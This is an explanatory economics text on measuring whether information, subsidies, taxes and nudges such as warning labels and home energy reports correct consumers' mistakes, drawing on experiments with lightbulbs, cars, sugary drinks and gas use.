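As a subsidy for CFLs rises, people who only slightly prefer incandescents switch first, and those who strongly prefer them switch last. Each increase does good if the people it persuades undervalue CFLs by more than they think they prefer incandescents. The table shows Allcott and Taubinsky's calculation, which treats a ban on incandescents like an unlimited subsidy.

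| Increase in subsidy | Share of buyers who switch | How much they think they prefer incandescents | How much they undervalue CFLs | Effect on welfare per package sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | 12.6% | $0.50 | $2.11 | +$0.20 |
| $1 to $2 | 5.2% | $1.50 | $2.16 | +$0.03 |
| $2 to $3 | 2.8% | $2.50 | $3.41 | +$0.03 |
| $3 to $4 | 3.0% | $3.50 | $1.77 | −$0.05 |
| $4 to $10 | 1.7% | $5 to $9 | $1.77 | −$0.08 |
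| $10 to a ban | 4.3% | $15 (assumed) | $1.77 | −$0.57 |

In the first row, each person who switches gains $2.11 − $0.50 = $1.61, and 12.6% of that is 20 cents. The best subsidy is $3, more than the $1 to $2 that electric utilities typically offered at the time. It produces a gain of 26 cents per package sold, compared with a loss of 44 cents under a ban.

The whole loss from the ban comes from the last row. The people in that row chose incandescents every time, even when these cost $10 and the CFL was free. Their choices show that they preferred incandescents by at least $10, but not by how much more. Allcott and Taubinsky assumed $15, the median answer when they asked people with such extreme preferences what it would take to change their minds. The loss would be 34 cents if they had assumed $12 and 60 cents if they had assumed $20. Even at the $10 minimum, the other figures in the table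 imply a loss of about 22 cents. The estimate of how much these people undervalue CFLs is also uncertain, because the experiment would have missed a change from a $20 preference to a $12 one.

A larger doubt concerns the surprisingly large number of participants who valued the two packages almost equally even after learning that the CFL would save them $40. If they took the $40 fully into account, they must have disliked CFLs by almost exactly $40, which would be a strange coincidence. Perhaps they expected to break the bulb or throw it away within a few years, in which case they had no mistake to correct. But they may also have kept neglecting savings that arrive a few cents at a time, a bias that the information screen wouldn't necessarily remove. In a rough calculation that assumed this bias and left out pollution, Allcott and Taubinsky found that a ban would bring a gain of $1.22 per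 package. Their case against the ban therefore applies only to the ignorance and inattention that their information removed.

### Why changes in sales are not enough

Most experiments record only what people buy, so researchers can't see how each person's valuation changes. Instead, they often estimate what price cut would have had the same effect on sales. In the lightbulb experiment, information raised the CFL's market share by 12 points at equal prices and by 7 points when the CFL was $1 cheaper. A $1 price cut raised the share by about 10 points. By this measure, the information had about the same effect on sales as a 94-cent discount. But the people who were close to switching had undervalued the CFL by $2.11 on average.

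The two measures differ because some buyers are more mistaken than others. If ten buyers each prefer incandescents by 50 cents, information might lead two of them to value the CFL at $10 more and not affect the other eight. The ten had undervalued the CFL by $2 on average, but only two would switch, whereas a 51-cent discount would have led all ten to switch. An analyst looking only at sales would conclude that the information was equivalent to a discount of much less than 51 cents. With other patterns of mistakes, this measure can be too high. If Allcott and Taubinsky had relied on the sales measure, they would have recommended a subsidy of $1 instead of $3.

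In *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (2026), List, Rodemeier and colleagues apply the sales measure to 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices. For example, nudges to save electricity reduce its use by 4.75% on average, which is equivalent to the effect of an 11% price increase if the price elasticity is 0.45. This conversion is useful for comparing the strength of nudges and taxes. But treating the 11% as the size of a mistake also requires assuming that the nudges correct mistakes, as List and colleagues do in their main analysis, and that people's mistakes are similar in size.

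### The same facts in a shop

Allcott and Taubinsky also tested the effect of information in four stores of a large home improvement chain in Boston, New York and Washington, DC, between July and November 2011. Research assistants offered shoppers in the lighting aisle a discount for answering a short survey on an iPad. For a random half of the 1,087 who completed it, the iPad then showed how the costs of CFLs and incandescents compared, based on how many bulbs the shopper wanted and how long the bulbs would be on each day. The assistants discussed these figures with shoppers for about three minutes but did not recommend either kind of bulb. Every shopper received a coupon for 10% off any bulb, and a random half received an additional 20% off CFLs.

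The discount raised the CFL's share of purchases by about 10 percentage points. Information raised it by 0.4 points, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 6 points with 90% confidence. Shoppers evidently hadn't all decided what to buy before they arrived, since the discount changed some of their choices.

Several things could explain the difference from the online result. The stores already had displays about electricity use, so the control group may have been well informed. Shoppers also faced hundreds of packages and may have lost track of the figures by the time they chose one. And because incandescents burn out sooner, people who like them buy bulbs more often and were more likely to be in the aisle. In the online experiment, information had less effect on such people. The store result makes a large bias less likely but can't rule one out, because the researchers saw only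 purchases, not valuations. As they point out, information could have changed valuations by $2 on average without changing market shares.

### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Someone who has just read about the advantages of CFLs may choose one to please the researchers. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect. Even with real money at stake, participants might give up a dollar or two to seem sensible.

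Allcott and Taubinsky checked for demand effects by also telling some participants about two drawbacks of CFLs, their mercury content and slow warm-up. These participants had less reason to think the researchers were promoting CFLs. If demand effects were important, the information should have changed their valuations much less than those of people who read only about the savings. The estimated difference was 35 cents, with a standard error of 56 cents, so the data are consistent with no demand effect but also with one of a dollar. Participants also had widely different ideas about the study's purpose, and those who scored high on a test of how readily they adapt their behavior to others did not react more strongly to the information.

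People who have already made 15 choices may also stick to them to be consistent, which would hide part of the effect. To test this, the researchers had some participants skip the first round and go straight to the information. Their choices afterwards were almost the same as those of informed participants who had completed both rounds.

### Fuel costs for car buyers

Demand effects are less likely when people spend thousands of dollars months after meeting a researcher. In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (2017; journal version 2019), Allcott and Knittel ran two experiments in which they gave information to people who were about to buy a car and later asked them what they had bought. The first took place at seven Ford dealerships between December 2012 and April 2014, and the second online in March 2015. After many participants dropped out or decided not to buy, 375 buyers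 remained in the first and 1,489 in the second.

The researchers asked people which cars they were considering, how much they drove and what they expected gas to cost. They then showed a random group the yearly and lifetime fuel costs of those cars. To make the amounts vivid, they converted them into other purchases, such as tickets to Hawaii or gallons of milk. Online participants had to answer a question about the figures correctly before continuing. At the dealerships, research assistants reported that about 85% of buyers in the information group had completed the presentation. Of the rest, one just wanted a Mustang for enjoyment and some were in a hurry.

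The information had almost no effect on the average fuel economy of the cars people chose. Informed buyers' cars used slightly more gas than the control group's, by 0.11 gallons per 100 miles in the dealership experiment and 0.03 online, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The average car used a little over 4 gallons per 100 miles. With 90% confidence, the results rule out a saving of more than 0.06 gallons per 100 miles at the dealerships and 0.04 online, which is about 6% of the typical difference between a buyer's first and second choices. Buyers could have responded much more, because the two cars they were considering differed by an average of 8.5 miles per gallon at the dealerships and 5.4 online.

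These results bear on the American fuel economy standards for 2011 to 2025. Regulators projected that the standards would save drivers $540 billion, mostly on gas, and reduce harm to others by an amount worth $61 billion, at a total cost of $125 billion. They said buyers would pass up such large savings without the standards partly because of ignorance and inattention. Allcott and Knittel show that, under simplifying assumptions, a standard meant to correct these errors should raise average fuel economy by as much as perfect information would. The dealership experiment rules out an effect of more than 1.1 miles per gallon, and the online experiment rules out an effect of more than 0.3. The standards at the time required increases of about 5.7 miles per gallon by 2016 and 16.2 by 2025, compared with cars sold in 2005.

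Neither sample was typical of American car buyers. When the researchers weighted the samples to resemble new-car buyers nationally, the upper limits rose to 3.1 and 0.6 miles per gallon, still well below what the standards required. But the experiments test only the kind of information the researchers provided, and other reasons for the standards, such as pollution, would remain even if every buyer were fully informed.

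### What a null result can mean

Car buyers' answers about fuel costs suggest that many were confused. Before receiving any information, 45% of the dealership group and 59% of the online group gave the same fuel cost for their first and second choices, even though the cars had different ratings. Another 8% in each group got the order wrong. The answers were rough guesses, and the researchers didn't pay people for accuracy. Still, the answers were somewhat informative, since people who reported larger differences in fuel costs tended to buy more efficient cars.

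Yet buyers may not all have erred in the same direction. The median buyer at the dealerships overestimated the fuel cost of their first-choice car by 20%, and the median online participant was almost exactly right. If some people overestimate fuel costs and others underestimate them, information can improve both groups' choices without changing the average car. One buyer might learn that she can afford to run the minivan she needs, while another gives up a truck that would have cost too much to run. A stricter fuel-economy standard would help the second buyer but harm the first. Finding no effect on average fuel economy is evidence against a systematic bias, but individual buyers may still be making costly mistakes.

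A null result could also mean that the information didn't sink in. Measuring beliefs before the information and again around the time of purchase can help distinguish these explanations:

| Beliefs before the information | Beliefs at the time of purchase | Likely reason why purchases didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average | Right on average | Buyers had no systematic mistake, though individual errors may cancel out |
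| Wrong | Corrected | Buyers don't care much about the fact, or don't think of it when choosing |
| Wrong | Still wrong | Buyers didn't understand or believe the information, or forgot it |

Taking another measurement right after people see the information can separate forgetting from disbelief. Allcott and Knittel did something similar by asking online participants how likely they were to buy each car. Immediately after seeing the fuel costs, people leaned slightly more toward the more efficient car, by the equivalent of going from 25 to 25.2 miles per gallon. Oddly, they also rated fuel economy as less important than the control group did, and would pay $92 less for an improvement of 5 miles per gallon. When Allcott and Knittel repeated these last two questions 4 to 18 months later, the differences between the groups had disappeared.

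Forgetting may be only part of the explanation. In the dealership follow-up, only 48% of the informed group remembered receiving information about gas costs, and 16% of the control group mistakenly said they remembered it too. But the information also had no detectable effect on people who bought a car relatively soon afterwards. The researchers couldn't resolve this with their belief data, because people's answers varied too much to show whether the information had made their beliefs more accurate.

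Allcott and Knittel list other reasons their information could have been inadequate. Buyers may find it hard to use the facts they have, may distrust the source, or may need figures for cars they haven't yet considered. Only about half of the dealership group and a third of the online group bought one of the two models they had named. But new cars already carry fuel economy labels. If buyers remain uninformed despite the labels and a personal presentation, information alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

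The lightbulb experiment also shows that people who are given information may not absorb it. After making their final choices, participants estimated how much a CFL saves in electricity costs over its lifetime. Only about 30% of the informed group gave an answer between $36, the correct figure, and $40, the total saving that nearly all of them had typed in earlier. In this 30%, the information raised willingness to pay by about a third more than in the informed group as a whole. If everyone had absorbed the facts as well as they did, the estimated bias might have been larger, and the loss from a ban would have been 22 cents per package instead of 44. However, the people who remembered the figure may have been those who cared most about saving money.

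### True facts that mislead

Information can also change people's choices by making their beliefs less accurate. In *Information Nudges, Subsidies, and Crowding Out of Attention*, Rodemeier and Löschel (2023) tested two banners about the energy savings of LED bulbs on more than 640,000 visitors to the German site of a large online lighting shop. A random third saw a banner showing that an LED bulb, the most efficient type, uses 90% less electricity than an incandescent bulb. For another third, the banner added that this saves an average of about €11 a year. The rest saw no banner. Visitors couldn't close the banner, and it stayed on every page until checkout, so they had little chance to forget it.

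Showing only the percentage raised demand for LEDs by 24%. When the banner also gave the amount in euros, demand for LEDs did not rise, and demand for the less efficient CFLs rose by about 300%.

When Rodemeier and Löschel surveyed visitors to the shop, they found that those who saw no banner already overestimated the savings from LEDs. The percentage banner increased this overestimate, while the euro banner brought beliefs closer to the truth. The 24% increase therefore reflected a growing mistake, even though the banner was accurate. An analyst who saw only that increase might wrongly conclude that buyers had undervalued LEDs. A government might still prefer the percentage banner, because the researchers estimate that better information benefits buyers only slightly, while the switch to less efficient bulbs could add substantially to pollution.

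The experiment also tested whether information changes how people respond to prices. Within each group, the researchers randomly offered visitors 20% off one of four types of bulb, or no discount. Both banners made the discounts less effective, and the response to the LED discount fell by up to 60%. Visitors became less sensitive to the prices of nearly all types of bulb, including those without a discount. Rodemeier and Löschel think the banners most likely drew attention away from prices. If so, even a banner that corrects people's beliefs replaces one mistake with another, so it isn't a pure nudge, and the choices people make after seeing it aren't a reliable benchmark.

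A subsidy that buyers partly overlook has to be larger, just as a tax does. Rodemeier and Löschel estimated that the best subsidy could be up to 150% larger than the standard formula implies when the government combines it with information. In the version published in 2025, the figure is 200%. Information sometimes strengthens the effect of prices instead of weakening it. Rodemeier and Löschel cite a 2014 study by Katrina Jessoe and David Rapson in which households cut their electricity use more in response to price increases if they could also see their consumption in real time.

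## Whether labels and nudges reduce mistakes or only shift purchases

The percentage banner in the German lighting shop increased sales of LED bulbs by making visitors' beliefs less accurate. Even when a message isn't misleading, sales figures alone don't show whether people are choosing better, because they don't show whose purchases changed. A nudge is a label, reminder, default or comparison that changes behavior without changing prices or removing options. Researchers often call a nudge successful if it moves average behavior in the intended direction, but Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) show in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* that such a nudge can still do harm.

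### Equal drops in sales with opposite results

Suppose one soda drinker pays no attention to health and overvalues soda by 30 cents a litre, while another thinks about health a lot and values soda correctly. For every cent per litre by which either misjudges soda, their purchases change by one litre a year. The inattentive buyer therefore buys 30 litres too many and, by the triangle formula, loses ½ × $0.30 × 30 = $4.50 a year, while the careful buyer loses nothing.

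Now the government puts a warning label on every bottle. The inattentive buyer ignores it, as he ignores other health information. The label worries the careful buyer so much that she undervalues soda by 20 cents a litre and gives up 20 litres that were worth their price to her. This costs her ½ × $0.20 × 20 = $2. The table compares this label with one that affects only the inattentive buyer.

| | Inattentive buyer's mistake | Careful buyer's mistake | Average mistake | Change in total purchases | Total yearly loss |
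|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +30 cents | 0 | 15 cents | none | $4.50 |
| Label affects only the careful buyer | +30 cents | −20 cents | 5 cents | −20 litres | $6.50 |
| Label affects only the inattentive buyer | +10 cents | 0 | 5 cents | −20 litres | $0.50 |

Both labels reduce sales by 20 litres and the average mistake by 10 cents, but one raises the loss and the other nearly eliminates it. Because each person's loss grows with the square of their mistake, the average loss depends on how much mistakes differ as well as on their average:

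average loss = ½ × demand slope × (average mistake² + variance of mistakes)

The demand slope, the change in purchases for each cent of misjudgment, is one litre here. The variance is the average squared distance from the average mistake. Without a label, the average loss is ½ × (15² + 15²) = 225 cents. With the label that affects only the careful buyer, it rises to ½ × (5² + 25²) = 325 cents.

If the label effect is the amount by which a label changes someone's willingness to pay, then:

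change in variance = 2 × covariance of mistakes and label effects + variance of label effects

If the label lowers willingness to pay most among people who overvalue the product most, the covariance is negative, which reduces the spread of mistakes. The variance of label effects always adds to that spread, so a label that people interpret in different ways has to be well targeted just to avoid increasing it. Energy labels on American appliances, for example, use national average prices and usage, so they may be right on average but wrong for most households.

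### When the average effect stops mattering

Suppose instead that everyone overvalues soda by 20 cents a litre and that drinking it imposes no cost on others. A tax of 20 cents a litre corrects everyone's purchases exactly. If a label then removes the mistake for half of the buyers and doesn't affect the rest, no single tax suits both groups. The best single tax is 10 cents, which leaves buyers who still overvalue soda drinking 10 litres a year too many and the others 10 litres too few. Each buyer loses 50 cents a year. The label has therefore lowered welfare, the total gain to buyers, sellers, the government and anyone else affected, even though it has made nobody's judgment worse.

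Without a tax, the same label would have reduced the average loss from $2 to $1. But an optimal tax can already correct the average mistake, so a label can add only a change in the spread of mistakes.

The average effect also doesn't matter if prices fully offset it. When supply is fixed, a label that puts some buyers off lowers the price until other people buy what they gave up, so total sales stay the same and only who gets the product changes. In most markets, prices offset part of the effect. Economists measure this with the pass-through rate, the share of a tax on sellers that is added to the price. If it is 80%, a label that lowers willingness to pay by an average of $1 also lowers the price by 20 cents, so people who ignored the label buy slightly more than before.

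For a market with no tax, the effect of a label is approximately:

welfare effect = −½ × demand slope × (pass-through × change in average mistake² + change in variance)

In this formula, a mistake includes any cost to others, since buyers ignore that too. With an optimal tax, or with a pass-through rate of zero, only the change in variance remains in the formula. The formula assumes that sellers charge no more than their costs. If they have market power, their high prices discourage purchases as a tax would, so removing a mistake that offsets those prices can do harm.

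### Fuel economy and drink labels

To estimate the change in variance, researchers need to know how mistaken each person is and how a label affects that same person. Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments that measured both.

In April 2021, researchers asked car owners from a panel that recruits Americans at random to imagine that their car had broken down and that they would lease another for three years. The owners reported their mileage and gas price for 2019, and what they would pay per year for each of four sedans if gas were free. The researchers subtracted each car's gas costs from that amount to get its true value to the owner. The owners then chose between a Ford Fusion, which gets 23 miles per gallon, and similar sedans that get 30, at various prices. They earned more if their choices matched the values implied by their earlier answers, so the researchers could count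 any departure from those values as a mistake.

In a second round of choices, most participants saw one of four labels, and a control group saw none. The labels showed the official mileage rating, the official average fuel cost, the fuel cost for the participant's own driving, or a government mark for cleaner vehicles. The researchers analyzed 1,267 people after dropping 822 whose answers were among the most extreme.

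The drinks experiment followed in the fall, with 2,619 people recruited through Facebook. They took the nutrition test and answered the self-control question from the soda study. Three days later, they chose between 12-packs of their favorite sugary drinks and sugar-free drinks with similar flavors, such as Coca-Cola and cola-flavored sparkling water. About 22% received a drink they had chosen, with its price deducted from their $15 payment. In the second round, participants saw enlarged nutrition facts, a stop-sign warning, a graphic warning or no label. The researchers converted the survey answers into each person's bias using the soda study's coefficients, so this experiment relies on that study's assumptions.

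Because people's valuations changed somewhat between rounds even without a label, the researchers attributed only the extra variation in the label groups' changes to differences in how people responded to labels.

| | Fuel economy labels, per car per year | Drink labels, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | $135 | $2.56 |
| Average cost to others | $50 | $1.22 |
| Average change in willingness to pay for the more harmful product | −$59 | −$0.43 |
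| Standard deviation of that change | $174 | $0.86 |
| Welfare effect with no tax | −$0.07 | +$0.11 |
| Part due to the average effect | +$4.36 | +$0.18 |
| Part due to the spread | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |
| Welfare effect with an optimal tax | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |

Both kinds of label moved choices in the intended direction. The average changes were large enough to reduce the less efficient car's market share by about 4 percentage points and that of sugary drinks by about 6. But they offset only 32% of the combined bias and external cost for cars and 11% for drinks. Because people's responses varied so much, the estimated spread of mistakes grew in both experiments. Without a tax, the drink labels still raised welfare somewhat, while the benefit and harm of the car labels almost cancelled out. With an optimal tax, both reduced welfare.

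The drink labels had less effect on people with more bias. For instance, the graphic warning's effect on people who said they "definitely" drank more than they should was only a little over a third of its effect on everyone else. The graphic warning reduced willingness to pay by 51 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for the nutrition facts, but its estimated welfare gain without a tax was slightly smaller, at 10 cents compared with 12. These welfare estimates leave out any discomfort that the labels cause. People who knew less about nutrition seemed to respond somewhat more to the labels, though this could be due to chance. Labels may therefore do more to reduce mistakes caused by ignorance than mistakes caused by weak self-control.

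### How firm are these results?

The car experiment is too imprecise to show that fuel economy labels do harm. Changing the covariance between bias and label effects by one standard error would change the welfare estimate by about $13 a year, far more than the estimated loss of 7 cents. When Allcott and colleagues analyzed the four car labels separately, three had small positive estimated welfare effects even with an optimal tax.

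The evidence on drinks is more precise, but it depends partly on which participants are included. The theory concerns people close to switching between products. Among the 983 participants whose valuations were closest to market prices, the tendency of more biased people to respond less was too weak to distinguish from zero. Their responses varied almost as much as the whole sample's, so the estimated spread of mistakes still increased.

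A harder problem is that a label may correct mistakes the survey doesn't measure. Suppose a woman who knows a lot about fats and fiber learns from a label that lemonade contains far more sugar than she thought. The survey records little bias for her, so the method treats her response as noise even though she corrected a mistake. Allcott and colleagues rule this out by assuming that errors in their measure of bias are unrelated to the label's effects, which they consider perhaps their strongest assumption. If labels do correct such unmeasured mistakes, the drink labels were better targeted than the estimates suggest. The car experiment measures mistakes more directly, but none of its participants actually leased a car.

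Allcott and colleagues expect differences in people's responses to matter outside their experiments, though they don't expect their exact numbers to hold there. They suggest that researchers compare shoppers' purchases before and after a label appears in stores and relate the changes to survey measures of bias.

### Nudges measured as price changes

List and colleagues compare electricity nudges with an 11% price increase, and make similar comparisons for water, alcohol, cigarettes and flu vaccination. They call the price change in each comparison the equivalent price change.

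Typical nudges were reports comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbors', warnings on cigarette packs, and reminders to get a flu shot. The table gives the results for each market, assuming no taxes or subsidies to begin with. The return per public dollar is the benefit to society from each dollar the government spends on nudges. The yearly gains are per household for electricity and water, and per person for the other markets.

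| Market | Average effect of nudges | Equivalent price change | Return per public dollar | Yearly gain from nudges | Yearly gain from the best tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −4.75% | 11% tax | $2.03 | $104 | $744 |
| Water | −6.5% | 17% tax | $2.33 | $23 | $26 |
| Alcohol | −19% | 34% tax | $4.38 | $196 | $278 |
| Cigarettes | −14% | 28% tax | $19.95 | $104 | $69 |
| Flu vaccination | +35% | 104% subsidy | $62.14 | $28 | $61 |

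Flu nudges have the highest return because they cost only about 55 cents a person and each vaccination also protects other people. A dollar spent on subsidizing flu shots returns $2.59. Taxes raise money instead of spending it, so a lower cost per dollar raised is better. Raising a dollar by taxing electricity costs society 34 cents, since the tax also reduces mistakes and pollution. Taxing water costs 87 cents per dollar raised.

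Some of these figures are based on little data. The flu elasticity comes from nine estimates, and List and colleagues found 44 usable figures on what nudges cost. They also found signs that journals favor studies that find nudges have large effects on electricity use, smoking and vaccination. Correcting for this greatly reduces the estimated return on cigarette nudges but leaves it above that of cigarette taxes.

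### Why price changes usually achieve more

A cheap nudge can have a high return per dollar and still achieve little in total, because its effect on behavior is limited. Taxes and subsidies can be as large as the problem requires. They can also address harm to others, which remains when a nudge only corrects buyers' own mistakes. In the electricity calculation, buyers' mistakes are worth about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, but pollution costs 19 cents. The best subsidy for a $41 flu shot is $196, mostly because the shot protects other people, so the government would pay people $155 to get one.

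The $744 gain from taxing electricity relies on a lot of extrapolation. The best tax would add 20 cents to a price of 13 cents. List and colleagues assume a straight demand curve, which implies that households would use about 70% less electricity under this tax, while the average nudge in their data reduces use by less than 5%. The high estimated cost of carbon emissions also raises the gain, but taxes still come out ahead when the researchers use the much lower cost in US government guidance.

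Cigarettes are the exception because smokers' mistakes are large compared with the harm to others, which List and colleagues put at 68 cents a pack. A uniform tax can cover that harm and the average mistake, but it corrects too much or too little for smokers whose mistakes differ from the average. A perfect nudge would remove everyone's mistake but leave the harm to others. In this model, the nudge is therefore better if the standard deviation of mistakes is larger than the harm to others per unit.

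### If nudges remove only part of the mistake

The main analysis assumes that nudges are perfect in this sense. It estimates the size of people's mistakes from their response to nudges, then assumes the nudges removed those mistakes. The figures in the table therefore can't show whether nudges correct mistakes or only shift purchases.

List and colleagues also consider nudges that remove only a fraction θ of each person's mistake. The same response then implies a larger mistake:

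average bias = equivalent price change × price / θ

They take θ from the two label experiments, using 0.44 for electricity and water and 0.17 for the three health markets. The average bias for an $8 pack of cigarettes rises from about $2.25 to $13. The estimated gains from taxes and subsidies increase because there is more bias to correct. The gains from nudges also increase, even though each nudge now leaves part of the bias in place. Taxes become better than nudges for cigarettes, while the ranking in the other four markets stays the same.

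This version still assumes that a nudge shrinks everyone's mistake by the same proportion, which would narrow the spread of mistakes, but the label experiments suggest that the spread grows. List and colleagues accept that allowing for this would lower the gains from nudges, so their estimates with partial correction are upper bounds on those gains.

They also use differences in average effects between studies to help infer how much individuals differ. Allcott and colleagues objected to this inference when List, Rodemeier and colleagues presented an earlier version of the analysis in *Judging Nudging*. Average effects can be similar in every city even if a nudge affects some residents strongly and others not at all.

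The benefit of a nudge also depends on existing taxes. American cigarette taxes average $3.01 a pack, almost exactly the $3.00 that List and colleagues calculate as optimal when nudges fully correct mistakes. Accounting for current taxes changes the estimated effect of cigarette nudges from a gain of $104 per smoker to a loss of $6.40, because the nudges push smoking below the best level and reduce tax revenue. American taxes on electricity, water and alcohol are far below the calculated optimum, so reducing average consumption of those goods would still do good.

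## What people would pay to receive or avoid a nudge or information

A graphic warning can spoil a soda for someone who buys it anyway. Sales records don't show that unpleasantness, or the effort, guilt and pride of people who do change what they buy. Economists can account for these effects by asking people what they would pay to receive or avoid the nudge.

Suppose a household burns 100 units of gas in a winter at $1 each, and a letter from the gas company leads it to burn 90. The household's use changes by one unit for every one-cent change in the price or apparent value of a unit. The table shows three ways the letter could have had this effect.

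| What the letter does | Savings on the bill | Value of the warmth given up | Guilt or pride | Net effect on the household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a mistake of 10 cents a unit | +$10 | −$9.50 | none | +$0.50 |
| Causes 10 cents' worth of guilt for each unit burned | +$10 | −$10.50 | −$9 | −$9.50 |
| Causes 10 cents' worth of pride for each unit below the neighbors' 120 | +$10 | −$10.50 | +$3 | +$2.50 |

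The example follows a model in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016; published in 2019). Gas use falls by the same amount in all three rows, so an analyst with only meter readings can't tell whether the letter helped or harmed the household. Guilt changes behavior as a tax of 10 cents a unit would, but it raises no revenue. A household that knew how each letter would affect it would pay up to 50 cents to receive the first, up to $9.50 to avoid the second, and up to $2.50 to receive the third.

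### Offering households money or letters

Allcott and Kessler applied this idea to home energy reports. These one-page letters compare a household's energy use with that of about 100 neighbors in similar-sized homes, and include smiley faces for using less and energy-saving tips. By mid-2015, the company Opower was regularly sending them to 15 million households in nine countries.

The experiment covered 19,929 gas customers of Central Hudson, a utility in upstate New York. Opower sent a random half of them up to four reports in the winter of 2014–15. The researchers then surveyed the recipients by mail and phone about receiving four more the following winter. By then they had seen several reports, so they knew roughly what they were being offered.

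The mail survey contained seven choices between the reports and money. A household that chose four reports plus a $9 check over a $10 check alone valued the reports at $1 or more. If it also chose a $10 check alone over four reports plus a $5 check, it valued them at no more than $5. Other choices let households show that they disliked the reports. For example, a household that chose a $9 check alone over four reports plus a $10 check gave up $1 to stop the reports.

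The utility drew one of the seven choices by lottery, as in the lightbulb experiment, and carried it out. But Central Hudson had to keep sending reports to meet state energy-saving rules, so the lottery had a 98.6% chance of picking the choice between a $1 check alone and four reports plus a $10 check. Nearly everyone took the reports in that choice. The survey didn't mention these odds, so they shouldn't have affected people's answers.

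### Who wanted the reports

Households were willing to pay an average of $2.81 for the four reports, after weighting respondents to resemble all recipients. About 20% of respondents valued them at $9 or more. But 34% didn't want them even for free. About 15% would have given up at least $1 to stop them, and about 6% would have given up at least $9.

Before the second winter, only 16 of the nearly 10,000 recipients had contacted the utility to cancel the reports. Far more people disliked the reports than took the trouble to cancel them, so a low opt-out rate is poor evidence that people welcome a nudge.

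The valuations seem to reflect more than expected savings. Among people who answered by phone, 39% thought more reports wouldn't reduce their gas use at all, yet their valuations varied as widely as those of people who expected to save. Most respondents said the reports made them feel neither proud nor guilty, and the rest mentioned pride more often than guilt. Heavy users were more likely to feel guilty or pressured.

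The researchers also reminded a random third of households that the reports compare them with their neighbors. This lowered the average valuation by 69 cents, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Still, 49% of people said they would like the reports less without the comparison, and only 11% said they would like them more.

### How far the usual evaluation overstates the gain

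Regulators typically judge such programs by comparing the value of the energy saved with the cost of the program. This leaves out what households give up to save energy, such as money spent on insulation or the comfort of a warmer room. The table compares that approach with one based on willingness to pay, using Allcott and Kessler's final estimates for the second winter.

| Per household | Counting bill savings | Counting willingness to pay |
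|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the household | +$4.91 | +$2.81 |
| Less pollution | +$2.71 | +$2.71 |
| Revenue the utility loses, beyond what it saves on gas | −$2.53 | −$2.53 |
| Cost of the reports | −$2.22 | −$2.22 |
| Net gain | +$2.87 | +$0.77 |

Allcott and Kessler report in the published version that the usual approach overstates the gain by a factor of 3.7. The $2.10 difference between bill savings and willingness to pay is the value of the money, time, discomfort and guilt involved in saving energy, minus any pleasure people got from the reports. *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that helped fund the study, describes the full $2.10 as costs that households incurred to save energy.

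The factor of 3.7 is very uncertain because the estimated saving of $4.91 has a 95% confidence interval from about 15 cents to $9.67. The hidden costs could be much larger than $2.10, or they could be zero. The net gain of 77 cents depends less on this estimate, because the benefit of less pollution and the utility's lost revenue nearly cancel each other out, however large the savings are.

The net gain depends on how much the reports were worth to the three-quarters of households that answered neither survey. If they all valued the reports at zero, the average valuation would fall to 60 cents and the program would lose about $1.44 per household. Allcott and Kessler consider this assumption too extreme, because people who answered only after several phone calls valued the reports about as much as those who answered the first call.

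Allcott and Kessler also made a rough calculation for all the reports Opower had sent by January 2017. If households gave up nothing to save energy, the total gain would be $1.22 billion. If every household's benefit was 57% of its savings, as in the New York experiment, the gain would be $600 million. They call this calculation speculative because it applies a ratio from one winter of a gas program to several years of mostly electricity programs.

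People value the reports so differently that sending them only to those who want them would do more good. But when a utility in Ohio offered free reports to 250,000 customers, only 1.5% signed up. Allcott and Kessler instead used household characteristics to predict who would benefit, and estimated that sending the same number of reports to those households would double the gain.

### Pride, shame and discomfort

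An average valuation can hide large gains and losses. Suppose a gym plans to send all its members a list of how often each of them came. Someone who expects to come 15 times might pay $4 to be on the list, while someone who expects to come once might pay $4 to be left off it. With equal numbers of each, the average is zero. Attendance may still rise, partly because the second group wants to avoid embarrassment.

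Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, developed a way to put a money value on the feelings that public recognition causes, and used it in experiments on exercise and charitable behavior. Recognition motivated people in every experiment, but high performers gained substantially from these feelings while low performers lost substantially. A gym that judged public recognition by attendance alone would miss these effects, and the losses would fall on the people it most wanted to encourage. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the calculations for one of the experiments, in which students, laboratory participants and people online performed a task. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that other people would respond the same way.

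People can also differ in how they value calorie labels. In *Welfare effects of nudges* (2019), Thunström asked participants to imagine ordering a restaurant meal and tested the effect of calorie labels, which the United States introduced on menus nationwide in 2018. The labels made people with low self-control feel worse and people with high self-control feel better. The average participant valued the labels positively, but people with low self-control valued them negatively in the short term. They also cut back less on high-calorie meals than other people did, so they benefited less from labels that made them feel worse. Since the meals were hypothetical, the valuations are weaker evidence than choices involving real money.

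The discomfort may not last long. *Facing it* (2021) used facial-expression software to measure people's reactions to calorie information about a snack. The information affected their emotions while they were choosing, in ways that varied with how health-conscious they were, but not while they watched movie clips afterwards. Even brief discomfort could add up, though, for someone who sees calorie counts at every lunch.

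Emotional costs also complicate attempts to infer mistakes from behavior. In the model that List and colleagues use to compare nudges with taxes, a warning can reduce smoking both by correcting a mistake and by making each pack unpleasant:

equivalent price increase = part of the mistake corrected + unpleasantness per pack

If a warning reduces smoking as much as a price increase of $2.25 a pack, and 50 cents of that effect comes from disgust, the warning has corrected only $1.75 of the mistake. Smokers also feel that disgust, equivalent to losing 50 cents, with every pack they still smoke. List and colleagues set this unpleasantness to zero in their main analysis, noting that the 2025 experiments with fuel economy and drink labels found essentially none on average. But an analyst would also find an average of zero at the gym, where some members feel proud and others feel ashamed, and the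 two offset each other.

### When people misjudge what a nudge is worth

Willingness to pay measures the benefit of a nudge only if people can predict how it will affect them. This makes the method partly circular, because people who misjudge a product may also misjudge the value of information about it. For example, a smoker who thinks cigarettes are harmless has no reason to pay for a leaflet about cancer.

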